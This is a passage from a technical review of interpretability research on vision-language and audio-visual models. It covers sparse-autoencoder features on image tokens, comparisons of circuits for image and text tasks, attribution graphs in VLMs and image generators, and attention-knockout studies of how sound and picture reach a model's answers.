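The group-sparse loss improved alignment but made reconstruction worse, as expected from the analysis. Matching features afterwards was much better at finding the right caption or picture, and it didn't make reconstruction worse. At least in these embeddings, many concepts seem to have related but distinct directions for images and text, so a strongly aligned SAE probably creates some of its shared features.

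A created feature can still be useful for search, but it is a less reliable guide to what the model represents. With matching afterwards, one could build a detector by translating a text feature into its image counterpart instead of using the text feature directly. The translation would need checking, because correlation can also match features for different things that occur together, such as buses and roads.

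### A text SAE on image tokens

The results from CLIP may not apply to a VLM, in which a language model processes the image further. The most direct test is to apply a text model's SAE to image tokens. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (not the Chen team that studied audio-text fusion) did this with a version of LLaVA built on Google's Gemma-2B. The SAE came from the text-only Gemma-2B and had 16,384 features that were already labelled. They applied it to 100 small photographs from each of 100 classes and discarded features that appeared in more than 1,000 photographs.

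At the input, the feature labels were mostly unrelated to the pictures. The most common feature for dolphins was labelled "technical information related to cooking recipes and server deployment" and appeared for 30 of the 100 photographs. By layer 10, a feature for underwater animals and marine research appeared for 88. For skyscrapers, a feature for buildings and structures appeared for 87 at layer 12.

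At layer 12, a feature labelled as cloud computing and infrastructure appeared for 89 of 100 photographs of clouds. The feature may respond to the word "cloud" in any sense, and also to pictures associated with the word. Someone using it to detect discussions of computing would get false alarms from most photographs of clouds. A label that is accurate enough on text can therefore be wrong on images, even when the feature responds to them consistently.

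A simple classifier that used the SAE features to recognise the 100 classes nearly matched the image encoder's F1 score of 0.85 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). This shows that the features preserve information about the image, but not that their labels still apply to images. The classifier would recognise dolphins just as well if the feature labelled "recipes" were active for every dolphin image and no others.

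LLaVA's training had also changed the language model, so the SAE no longer fitted it exactly. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* by freezing Gemma-2-2B and a CLIP encoder and training only a linear projector between them. They applied existing text SAEs at every layer. In early layers, the SAEs reconstructed image tokens poorly and used far too many features. Reconstruction, sparsity and the match between feature labels and image content all converged at around layer 18 of 26.

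Image tokens may still have word-like content despite the early failure. The LatentLens experiments showed that image tokens at the input resemble words from later layers, but an SAE for an early layer has learned only what text looks like at that layer. Further training helps only partly. When *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) adapted text SAEs to a VLM, the error on text quickly fell almost to zero, but the error on image tokens fell more slowly and remained higher.

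The convergence also depends on the language model. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed it in two sizes of Gemma but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where image tokens fitted the text SAEs badly at every layer. A text-based detector that works on images in one model may therefore fail in another.

### Features active on more than one kind of token

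Researchers can also train one SAE on text and image tokens together. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) did this at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They asked people to describe a sample of features from their text examples and, separately, from their image examples. The share of features with matching descriptions rose with depth. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found a similar overlap in LLaVA-1.5. For most of the classes it examined, some of the most active 1% of features were the same for images of the class and for text about it.

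The image side of a shared feature is often less precise than the text side. A feature for a park bench, for example, may also be active on the grass. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained an SAE on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and scored each feature by the consistency of the inputs that activate it. At layer 15, the average score was 0.869 for text and 0.492 for images. They then grouped neighbouring patches that the model treats as related and trained features to cover whole groups. The share of features with matching image and text descriptions rose by 4.3% at layer 5. The text side of the shared features also became more consistent, although the new training terms applied only to image tokens.

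In sound, the pattern across layers can be quite different. Koriagin and colleagues found that 42.6% of features at CosyVoice3's first layer were active on both text and speech tokens, compared with 2.6% at the last. The count depends only on where a feature is most active, so it doesn't show that the model begins with shared concepts and loses them. CosyVoice3 also generates sound rather than answering questions about it, so its later layers have a different task from LLaVA's.

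### Can a direction from text change what a model sees?

Rajaram and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-NeXT uses the same directions for words and images. They subtracted the average activation for one class of image from the average for another and added the difference to the image tokens. This changed the model's descriptions as intended. For example, when they steered a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic scene. They then tried directions derived from text, using either the output matrix or the activations for the name of each class. These had no more effect than random directions.

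This may be because image tokens come to resemble text in the later layers, after the model has already moved the information it needs to other positions. Setting all the image tokens to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the descriptions. A text feature could therefore detect a concept in the late image tokens even though changing that feature there would have no effect.

Kravets and colleagues made text directions work on images by training the projector with an additional loss, the error of the text SAE on image tokens. They kept the encoder and the language model frozen. With DINOv2 as the encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, this roughly tripled how often the labels of the most active features matched something in the picture. They removed a cat from the model's description by subtracting the text SAE's "cat" direction from the image tokens over the cat, and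 replaced it with a dog by adding the "dog" direction.

The test used 100 photographs. Each description scored 2 if the object changed and the rest remained accurate, 1 if the object changed but the model invented other details, and 0 if the change failed. The average score was 1.43 for removing objects and 1.46 for replacing them. With an ordinary projector, the same changes scored 0.22 and 0.06. The shared directions therefore came largely from the additional training, but the model did use them.

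The method also depended on the image encoder. With CLIP in place of DINOv2, the scores were only 0.40 and 0.18, no better than with an ordinary projector. One likely cause is that CLIP doesn't keep information about an object in the patches that show it, so changing the patches over a cat, for example, has little effect. The token that most strongly activated an object's feature was inside the object's bounding box in only 20% of cases for CLIP, compared with 93% for DINOv2.

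## Does a model compute the same way on a picture as on a text?

A model may use the same feature for pictures and text but compute with it differently. If a VLM answers "three" both when it counts the bananas in a picture and when it counts the word "banana" in a list, it could be using one mechanism for both tasks or a separate one for each. This matters to anyone who studies a behaviour on text, where experiments are easier, and wants to predict or control it on images.

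### Swapping words and swapping images

Researchers usually look for a circuit with activation patching. Suppose they give a vision-language model a picture of a puppy on grass and ask whether the animal is a puppy or a goat. They corrupt the input so that the model no longer answers "puppy", then restore the activations from the clean run one part at a time. If restoring a part brings back the answer "puppy", that part is a candidate for the circuit.

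The result depends on how the researchers corrupt the input. In a text, they can replace "puppy" with another word that has the same number of tokens, so every other token keeps its position and the sentence stays ordinary. An image has no equivalent of a word, so earlier work on VLMs added random noise to the image's vectors. The noisy vectors may be unlike anything the model met in training, in which case the experiment partly measures how the model reacts to nonsense. (The audio experiments that replaced recordings with white noise raise the same concern.)

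In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) replace the noise with a second real image that differs in one meaningful property. Their method, NOTICE, takes these pairs from labelled datasets. One dataset labels each picture by subject, verb and object, so "puppy, lying, grass" can be paired with "goat, lying, grass". Other pairs show the same kind of object in different states, or faces with different emotions. The two pictures are separate photographs, so their backgrounds also differ somewhat, but the researchers argue that image encoders are robust to such small differences. They got similar results when they used an image generator to change one part of a photograph, such as by moving a man from sand to a chair.

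Golovanevsky and colleagues compared patching with image pairs to patching with noise in LLaVA-1.5 and in BLIP, an older VLM. They looked at the MLPs, the small networks in each layer that process every position separately. With noise, only the last MLP layers seemed to matter. With image pairs, the early and middle layers seemed to matter, much as they do when the researchers swap words instead. They take this agreement with text as a sign that image pairs are more reliable than noise. That is plausible, but it assumes that a model should process images and text in similar layers, which is part of what patching is supposed to find out.

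### One task in two formats

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested this directly. They wrote five tasks in two matched versions, one with an image and one with a text that gives the same information:

- counting objects of one kind, in a picture or in a list such as "book tree book cup"
- arithmetic with two numbers, typed as text or printed on a white image
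- naming the colour of an object from its position in a row
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark, given a photograph or a name
- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral

They ran the tasks on three VLMs. The table gives accuracy on the text version, then on the image version.

| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour by position | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
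| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3% / 70.9% | 99.2% / 67.6% | 86.8% / 74.2% | 73.5% / 68.1% | 97.4% / 92.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.3% / 66.1% | 25.7% / 22.7% | 77.4% / 80.6% | 83.4% / 45.0% | 98.3% / 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3% / 73.4% | 99.0% / 87.5% | 76.1% / 46.0% | 80.7% / 66.5% | 98.7% / 92.6% |

The models were usually better on text, although Pixtral was better on images in two tasks. The researchers wanted to know whether different circuits explain the gap.

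A part of the circuit, in their analysis, is either one attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between positions) or one neuron in an MLP, at a particular position in the prompt. There are far too many of these to patch one at a time, so the researchers estimate the effect of each patch. They pair every prompt with another from the same task that has a different answer, and compute

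importance of u = |(a′ − a) × g|

Here a and a′ are the activations of part u on the two prompts. The gradient g measures how strongly a small change in that activation would shift the model's preference between the two answers, averaged over several blends of the two inputs. If a neuron's activation is 2 on one prompt and 5 on the other, and g is 0.1, its importance is 0.3. Both prompts contain real images rather than noise, but the blends are not natural inputs.

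The circuit consists of the highest-scoring parts. To test it, the researchers replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with those from the other prompt and measure how much of the model's preference for the correct answer survives:

faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

D is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the other one. The subscripts refer to the circuit alone, a model with every part replaced, and the intact model. If these differences are 4.2, 1 and 5, the faithfulness is 3.2/4, or 0.8. Nikankin and colleagues kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8. On average, it contained 7% of the model's parts for text and 15% for images, which have more tokens to process.

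### What the two circuits share

The researchers divided each circuit by position. The data positions hold the picture or the text that describes it, the query positions hold the question, and the model produces the answer at the last position. They measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, then rescaled it so that random circuits of the same size would score 0 and identical ones 1.

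The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the question and 38% at the last position. The 12% is surprisingly low, because the question has nearly the same wording in both versions.

Different parts may still do the same job, so the researchers swapped parts between the circuits. In the circuit for counting in pictures, for example, they replaced the parts at the question positions with the corresponding parts from the text circuit. Faithfulness hardly changed, and swapping the parts at the last position also had little effect. Swapping the parts at the data positions reduced faithfulness to the level of randomly chosen parts.

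The model therefore seems to process the question and produce the answer in much the same way for both formats, while it processes the picture and its description differently. This difference is somewhat less certain because a patch of an image has no matching word, so the researchers had to ignore position and switch on the exchanged parts at every position in the picture or description.

The exchange also changes how to interpret the 12%. If either set of parts is good enough, the model has several parts that can do the same work, and small differences in their scores may decide which ones enter a circuit. Two circuits found from different halves of the same text prompts might also overlap only partly, and measuring that overlap would give a better baseline than random circuits. This redundancy is also a practical problem, because disabling the parts found on text could leave an equivalent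 set that still works on images.

### Sending late visual tokens back to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues then asked why processing images differently from text leads to worse answers. At each layer, they compared every visual token with the tokens of the matching text and recorded the highest cosine similarity. The similarity rose with depth, but much of the rise came after the model had moved information from the picture to later positions. This fits Rajaram and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-NeXT hardly needs its visual tokens after layer 12.

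They tried to correct the timing with a method called back-patching, which needs no training:

1. Run the model on the picture and the question, and save the activations of all visual tokens at a late layer.
2. Run it again on the same input, and at an earlier layer overwrite the visual tokens with the saved activations.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, so that the question can draw on the more text-like visual tokens.

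For counting in Gemma, the best version moved activations from around layer 36 to around layer 5. On average, accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap to text. The gains varied widely, with Pixtral improving by 17.8 points on sentiment and Qwen2-VL by only 0.6 on colours. On 3,000 ordinary questions about photographs from the VQAv2 benchmark, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best for each model and task, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

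Back-patching also gives the visual tokens extra computation, because they pass through some layers twice. As a control, the researchers also back-patched the text versions. Text tokens are already text-like, so any gain should come from the extra computation. The gain was smaller for text than for images in about 79% of cases, but text had less room for improvement, especially in arithmetic, where two of the models already scored 99%. Repeating the back-patching almost always reduced accuracy, which is better evidence against a simple benefit from extra computation.

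Factual recall was the exception. Back-patching added only 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL and 1.8 for Gemma. In both models, the text control gained more for over half of the layer pairs. Pixtral gained 2.4 points, but its gap was 38 points. The researchers suggest that recognising a person or landmark may need better processing at the question's positions.

Back-patching works, but the explanation that it helps because late visual tokens are more like text is less convincing. A visual token from layer 36 resembles text at layer 36, but back-patching inserts it at layer 5, where text is represented differently. In the LatentLens experiments, visual tokens entering the language model also already resembled words from later layers, which a comparison within each layer would miss. Late visual tokens may help because they contain more useful information about the picture, whether or not they are more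 like text.

### The same mistakes in different models

Circuits can also differ between VLMs that make the same mistake. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied five VLMs that sometimes say an absent object is present. They corrupted images with noise and compared the effect of restoring each part of the model when it answered correctly and when it hallucinated. They then sorted the parts into a "grounding" pathway and a "hallucination" pathway.

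The choice of noise makes the sorting less certain, but the pathways also affect answers on ordinary images without noise. When the researchers reduced the output of the hallucination pathway, usually to a quarter or a half, hallucinations fell by 40–76% and accuracy fell by at most 2 points. Doing the same to an equal number of random parts tended to increase hallucinations slightly. Switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance.

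In all five models, hallucination parts were common in early layers and grounding parts in middle and late ones. The detailed profiles barely correlated, even between two sizes of InternVL3. Liu and colleagues conclude that VLMs share an overall organisation but differ in wiring. The evidence for the shared organisation is weaker, because it relies partly on statistical tests that found no significant difference between models, and such tests can miss real differences.

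The researchers also found that the grounding parts pushed towards the wrong answer whenever the model hallucinated. This finding is less informative because the "clean" run also ended in the wrong answer in those cases, so restoring its activations should usually bring that answer back.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, looked for signs that a model's answer is correct. Across 3,090 questions, two measures of how concentrated the model's attention was had almost no correlation with correctness (0.001 and −0.012), although people often trust a model more when its attention map, which shows the image patches it draws on, is concentrated on the relevant object. The models still needed the patches they attended to, since hiding the top 30% lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Attention maps can therefore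 show what a model draws on without showing whether it will interpret it correctly.

Probes on the models' activations did much better. On yes-or-no questions about objects, they predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.956 for LLaVA and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL, but only 0.738 for PaliGemma. On other benchmarks, the probability the model assigned to its answer sometimes predicted correctness better than the probes did. On yes-or-no questions, a probe can also score higher by learning which of the two answers is more often wrong.

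Mann and colleagues conclude that LLaVA concentrates this information in a few late neurons while the other models spread it widely, but their tests are too small to support a firm contrast. Switching off five neurons selected by a probe lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, a difference of four questions out of 200. Switching off five random neurons had no effect. In Qwen2-VL, switching off 2,000 of the 3,584 dimensions at one layer did not lower accuracy, but the model had answered only 55% of its 100 questions correctly before the intervention.

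### How an attribution graph adds up

Patching shows which parts of a model matter but not what they represent. An attribution graph uses features as its nodes, so people can try to read it as a sequence of concepts. It relies on transcoders, which here predict an MLP's output from its input. This lets researchers follow a feature through the MLP to features in later layers.

They first run the model on one input and fix the attention patterns at the values they had in that run, along with the scaling factors in the normalisation steps. Everything between two features is then linear, which means that doubling one feature's activation doubles its contribution to the other. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

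A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is the strength of the connection.

In the red bus example, suppose a "red patch" feature with activation 4 and connection weight 0.5 contributes 2 to the score of a target feature for red vehicles. A "bus" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.2 contributes 0.6, and a "blue sky" feature with activation 1 and weight −0.4 contributes −0.4. The total is 2.2. If the target's actual score is 2.5, excluding constants, the remaining 0.3 must come from elsewhere, such as the input embeddings or the transcoders' errors.

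The graph includes the errors as separate nodes. For each MLP, the error is its true output minus the transcoder's output. These nodes make the contributions add up exactly on the chosen input, even if the transcoders are poor and much of the influence comes from nodes that nobody can interpret. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information attention moved but not why the model attended to those places.

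### Mars, six fingers and photo captions

In February 2026, Yang, Xiong and colleagues built such graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 MLPs on both text and images. People then studied the inputs that activated each feature and grouped similar features by hand. Collecting these inputs for a single graph with about 1,000 features took 20 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

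When a model was given a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", a general "planet" feature led to more specific features and finally to one that combined the word "Mars" with the planet's appearance. Features for space shuttles were also active, although the picture contained none. Features that combined visual and verbal meaning appeared mainly from about layer 20 onwards.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth. The later features and the output changed to Earth. The researchers made all such changes in a replacement model, which uses transcoders in place of Gemma's MLPs, and judged the results by inspection. They tracked the transcoders' errors layer by layer but give no figure for how closely the complete replacement model matches Gemma. The Mars experiment therefore shows that the features control the replacement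 model, but it is only indirect evidence about Gemma.

Another graph covers the model's answer of "five" for a picture of a hand with six fingers. The researchers found a path from the image through features that combine the appearance of a hand with the number five, but no feature for six. The model scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits. They suspect that the image encoder failed to pass on the count or that the model ignored it. The missing feature fits both explanations, and the transcoders may also have failed to learn a feature that the model has. Probing the encoder's output for the number of fingers would be a more direct test.

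In May 2026, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues measured the fit of their own transcoders for the same Gemma model (*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*). On average, a transcoder for a single layer left 4.9% of the variance in the MLP's output unexplained, about the same as an SAE (4.8%). These small errors can build up when transcoders replace every MLP at once.

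The researchers used transcoder features to find the image patches that contributed most to a word in a caption. In their examples, deleting these patches lowered the word's probability more than deleting the patches chosen with SAEs. This confirms that the model relies on the patches, but not that it does so through the features in the graph, because the researchers changed the image and not the features.

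A control experiment paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with unrelated photographs. As expected, the graphs showed little connection between the image and the answer. Deleting the highest-ranked patches also had almost no effect, but the same would be true of deleting any patches if the model ignores the picture.

Damianos and colleagues then tried to detect hallucinations from the shape of the graphs. They summarised the graphs of 100 hallucinated and 50 correct answers with five numbers each, such as the average distance between connected tokens. A classifier using these numbers reached an AUROC of 0.68, which is some evidence of a signal but far too low for a usable detector. The differences were small, with the most active feature accounting for 5.3% of the total activation in hallucinations and 5.0% in correct answers.

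The features were also hard to interpret as single concepts. Only four of the 40,960 features in a typical layer were active for just one word or word piece, while 45 were active for all 2,413 in the test. A good feature can be active for several related words, since a "dog" feature should also respond to "puppy", but a feature that is active for every word gives little information about any of them.

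### From prompt to picture

Attribution graphs don't need a final word-prediction step, so they also work on image generators. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied them to FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into a picture in four steps. In its first 19 blocks, the prompt and the emerging picture have separate streams of activations, which exchange information only through attention. The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks.

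They built graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps and calculated how much of the influence came from each stream. The text stream's share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. The shift was similar in FLUX.1[dev], a related model, and smaller in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the text stream still contributed about 36% at the end.

An intervention confirmed the timing. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 26 of 36 pictures when done during the first two steps, and from none when done during the last two. This matches earlier work, which found that image generators rely on the prompt mainly at the start, so the result also supports the graphs.

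Mazur and colleagues also tested the complete replacement, with all 32 transcoders in place and no error correction. The final internal representation of the picture had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original. The pictures kept their overall composition and style but differed in details such as textures and small objects. Adding the saved errors made the match almost exact, as it must by construction. In a typical graph for an image feature, after the researchers removed minor connections, interpretable features accounted for 46% of the target's score and errors for 30%. For text features, the interpretable share was 84%.

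The interventions are stronger evidence than those on Gemma, because the researchers replaced only the generator MLPs whose features they were changing. People then labelled the resulting pictures without knowing which intervention had produced each one.

In one experiment, the prompts gave unusual colours to objects that the generator tends to colour red, such as a white stop sign. In the graph, features for the object's name activate a "red" feature in the image stream, which competes with the requested colour. Across eight prompts, the pictures had the requested colour 36.2% of the time. Suppressing the red feature raised this to 56.2%, and also suppressing three text features from the graph raised it to 82.1%. Suppressing instead three text features that are often active together with the red one worked almost as well, at 76.7%, but destroyed the object more often (21.7% of pictures,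 compared with 13.8%). When a vision-language model labelled the same pictures, the difference in destroyed objects was small and not statistically significant, so the graph's advantage over this simpler method is uncertain.

The graphs can also show where information fails to affect the picture. For the prompt "a room without a cat", a text feature for emptiness was active on "without", but the generator usually drew a cat. Amplifying this feature and related ones raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, while suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures. The text stream represented the negation, but the picture depended almost entirely on the word "cat".

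## What happens inside a model that sees, hears and reads at once?

A video shows a helicopter flying over a city, but its soundtrack contains only a crying baby and a child speaking. When a user asks the omni model Qwen2.5-Omni to describe what it hears, it reports a helicopter whose sound is "clear and distinct". It also mentions a child speaking, so the real soundtrack did influence part of the answer.

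*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tests models on videos whose sound conflicts with the picture, because in most videos a model can guess the sound from the picture. The researchers took clips from a collection of YouTube videos with human descriptions of the sounds. They gave 250 clips a soundtrack that didn't fit the picture and left another 250 unchanged. A language model then scored how well each caption matched the human description of the sounds. The 3-billion-parameter (3B) version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60% on the matching clips and 23% on the mismatched ones.

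### How attention knockout works

The low score doesn't show where the sound was lost. To find out, the researchers used attention knockout, which stops one group of tokens from drawing on another. In an attention step, position i gives each position j a weight:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d + M_ij)

The vectors q_i and k_j come from the activations at the two positions, and d is their dimension. The mask M_ij is normally 0 for earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones, which blocks them. For a knockout, researchers also set the mask to minus infinity for the connection they want to cut, such as the one from the words of the answer to the video tokens, so that its weight becomes zero. If the model's answer changes, the connection affected the original answer.

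Knocking out attention to one input also increases attention to the others, because the weights must still add up to 1. Suppose a position gives 50% of its attention to text, 30% to video and 20% to sound. Blocking the video raises text to 71% and sound to 29%.

### Sounds that don't reach the caption

Before cutting any connections, Selvakumar and colleagues applied the logit lens to the audio tokens. The top words included "drill", "engine" and "horse", some of them in Chinese. The words identified the source of a sound more reliably than the action, and rarely described the sound's qualities. By the judge's estimate, they captured 61.4% of the sounds in the human descriptions, while the captions scored 23%. The gap was also large in two other models, MiniCPM-o 2.6 (75.4% and 22.1%) and VideoLLaMA 2.1 (59.9% and 34.1%).

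The comparison favours the logit lens because the judge checked only whether the decoded words covered the real sounds, while captions also lost points for describing sounds that weren't there. The decoded words became meaningful mainly in the last five layers, so they are weak evidence about what the middle layers contain.

The knockouts are more informative. The researchers blocked the words of the answer from the video or audio tokens, nine neighbouring layers at a time, and asked the model to describe either what it saw or what it heard. The largest changes in the caption scores were roughly as follows:

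| Clips and task | Sound blocked | Video blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, describe the picture | none | −10% |
| Matching, describe the sound | −10% | −10% |
| Mismatched, describe the picture | none | −40% |
| Mismatched, describe the sound | −50% | +50% |

The effects on mismatched clips were strongest in the final layers. Blocking the video there improved the models' descriptions of the sound, by a large amount in VideoLLaMA 2.1 and a smaller amount in MiniCPM-o 2.6. This is direct evidence that the picture interferes. Part of the gain may come from the extra attention that the sound receives, but that is also a form of competition between picture and sound.

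Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model they treat as its base. At each step of a description, they gave Qwen2.5-VL the same video without sound and the same preceding text, then checked how it ranked the next token Qwen2.5-Omni had produced. Qwen2.5-VL ranked 66% of the tokens describing sounds first and 85% in its top three. The result was similar for InternOmni, which started from the weights of a vision-language model, with 71% ranked first. In the helicopter clip, the words about the helicopter were ranked first, but "child speaking" was not.

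This method probably understates how much the sound contributes, because once the omni model has written the start of "helicopter", a model that has never received the soundtrack can complete the word. Half of the clips also had matching sound, which a model can often guess from the picture. The researchers didn't retrain a model on more balanced data, so the link to training remains a plausible hypothesis.

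### Through the question, or straight to the answer?

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, traced a different route. They used multiple-choice questions about people talking in ordinary videos, such as what a man in a blue shirt says just before he puts on a red jacket. Their measure is the relative change in the probability of the letter the model had chosen:

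Δp = (p_knockout − p_base) / p_base

If a knockout lowers this probability from 0.8 to 0.6, Δp is −0.25. The researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly, and blocked seven layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, they found this order:

1. In the early to middle layers, video frames exchange information with one another. They also exchange it with the sound when the question requires matching the two closely.
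2. In the middle layers, the words of the question collect information from the video and the sound.
3. In the late layers, the last position, which produces the answer, draws on the question.

Blocking the last position's access to the video or the sound made little difference, so neither seems to reach the answer directly. The sound mattered for recognising what someone said, but much less for questions the model could answer mostly from the picture.

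Information takes a different route when a prompt contains several images and recordings. For example, a prompt might show pictures of four instruments, ask which one matches a recording, and then give the recording. Information flows from the pictures and the question to the recording's tokens, and directly from the pictures to the letters of the answer options. The last position draws on both the recording's tokens and the option letters.

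These findings conflict with the April study's conclusion that sound and picture enter the answer in the deepest layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues saw attention to the video jump at layer 31 of 36, but most of it went to a few "sink" tokens, which attract attention because of their unusually large activations. When they stopped all text positions from attending to video and sound from that layer onward, accuracy was 42.5%, compared with 42.2% without blocking. They suggest that the apparent integration in deep layers may just be attention to sink tokens.

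This could explain the attention that Selvakumar and colleagues measured, but it explains their knockouts less convincingly. Blocking tokens that carry no useful information shouldn't help a model name the right sounds. The difference between the tasks is a more likely cause. The model can settle on a single letter while it processes the question, but it may need to return to the video and sound for each new part of a caption. Suharitdamrong and colleagues acknowledge that captioning may use other routes. Their videos also had no mismatched soundtracks, so a fair comparison would use both tasks on the same mismatched clips.

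The route through the question also weakens one conclusion of the April study. When the clips matched, blocking the sound lowered the score for describing it by only about 10%, so Selvakumar and colleagues inferred that the model was guessing the sounds from the picture. But they blocked the sound only from the words of the answer, and it could still have reached those words through the question.

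### Matching a speaker to an utterance

A model may register every voice and every face but still connect them wrongly. Jung, Jang and Chung (2026) studied this in *Who Says What*, using artificial videos in which four animals, one in each corner of the screen, each say the name of a country. In one video, the tiger at the top right speaks last and says "Japan". The model has to complete the sentence "Japan is said by the".

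According to the researchers, models solve this with internal identifiers that don't depend on the content. The identifier of a spoken word is its place in the speaking order, and the identifier of an animal is its position on the screen. The process has three stages:

1. **Retrieve the anchor's identifier.** The anchor is the item named in the prompt. At the word "Japan", the activations encode that this was the fourth word spoken.
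2. **Select the target's identifier.** The model converts "fourth" into "top right".
3. **Retrieve the feature.** It uses the position to find what is there, and answers "tiger".

If the prompt names the tiger and asks for the word, the model goes from position to speaking order and then to "Japan".

The causal evidence comes from activation patching. In the original video, the monkey speaks third and the tiger fourth. A second video swaps their turns, but the tiger still says "Japan", so "tiger" is the correct answer for both. The researchers copied the output of the attention layers at the word "Japan" from the second run into the first. If this output encodes the speaking order, it should point to the third speaker, which in the first video is the monkey. The model's preference did shift towards the predicted animal. Copying the answer itself could not have caused the shift, because the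 answer was the same in both runs.

Jung and colleagues measured the shift with

score = (patched score of "monkey" − patched score of "tiger") − (original score of "monkey" − original score of "tiger")

If the original scores are 4 for "monkey" and 10 for "tiger", and the patch changes them to 9 and 7, the monkey score minus the tiger score rises from −6 to 2, so the result is 8. Similar swaps of the animals' positions had the strongest effect at the last position of the prompt in late layers. Replacing the animal itself had the strongest effect in the deepest layers. This order fits the three stages, although a high result doesn't necessarily mean the final answer changed.

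Without help, three of the four models tested were right 27–30% of the time, close to the 25% expected from choosing one of the four animals at random. The researchers therefore added the correct pairs for the other three animals to the prompt, an artificial aid that raised accuracy to at least 99%. A model could then also find the answer by elimination, but the patching results suggest that elimination isn't the whole explanation, since it wouldn't depend on the speaking order.

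To find out why the models fail without this help, the researchers patched in averaged activations from successful runs. Supplying the anchor's identifier barely helped. Supplying the target's identifier raised accuracy from 27.0% to 51.0% in video-SALMONN2+, from 29.6% to 49.0% in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B and from 28.7% to 45.4% in the 3B version, though about half of the answers were still wrong. The researchers conclude that the main weakness is the link between sound and picture. This is plausible, but the second patch also gives the model information much closer to the answer, so it should help more even if both stages are faulty.

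The fourth model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, scored 0% without help. This is worse than guessing, so it may have failed to answer in the required form. With help, it showed broadly the same three stages, with small deviations in the patching results. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the second stage began at the animal's name instead of the last position when the prompt named the animal and asked for the word. The pattern also appeared in about 2,000 real clips of two people talking, but it was weaker there and the evidence was only correlational.

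A simple remedy supports the diagnosis. The researchers used a separate program to draw a red box around whoever was speaking, and explained the box in the prompt. On a benchmark of social interactions, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 41.9% in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B and from 46.1% to 50.0% in MiniCPM-o 4.5. Accuracy barely changed in video-SALMONN2+ until the researchers trained the model on videos with such boxes.

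### Correct descriptions, wrong answers

In *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the failure occurs between describing an input and using it. A model can often describe a sound correctly when asked to, yet answer a question about the same clip wrongly. The researchers link this to how closely each visual or audio token resembles the answer:

alignment of token j = highest cosine similarity between h_j and any r_k

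Here h_j is the token's activation at the last layer, and r_k is the activation at the k-th token of the answer. On average, visual and audio tokens scored lower than text tokens and received less attention, even when the text was irrelevant.

The researchers then set groups of visual and audio tokens to zero. Zeroing the tokens with the highest alignment harmed the answers most but hardly affected the descriptions. However, the test for descriptions was lenient, because one correct key element was enough to pass. A description that mentions "a man speaking" may pass even if the model did not register the words the question is about. Alignment is also unlikely to be the cause of the problem, since no later step uses these last-layer activations.

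Their remedy is to have the model describe the sound or picture first, then answer using both the description and the original input. On OmniBench, a test that requires combining images and sound, this raised the accuracy of seven models by an average of 7.3 points. The gains ranged from 1.0 for Qwen3-Omni to 13.4 for a small version of Gemma 4.

Some of the errors seem to come from poor perception, though. In one comparison, the models described the sound in a separate step before answering. This raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score by only 0.5 points and Gemma's by 3.4. Giving them correct descriptions from the dataset instead raised their scores by 7.9 and 16.5 points. If the models had extracted everything they needed from the sound, their own descriptions should have helped nearly as much.

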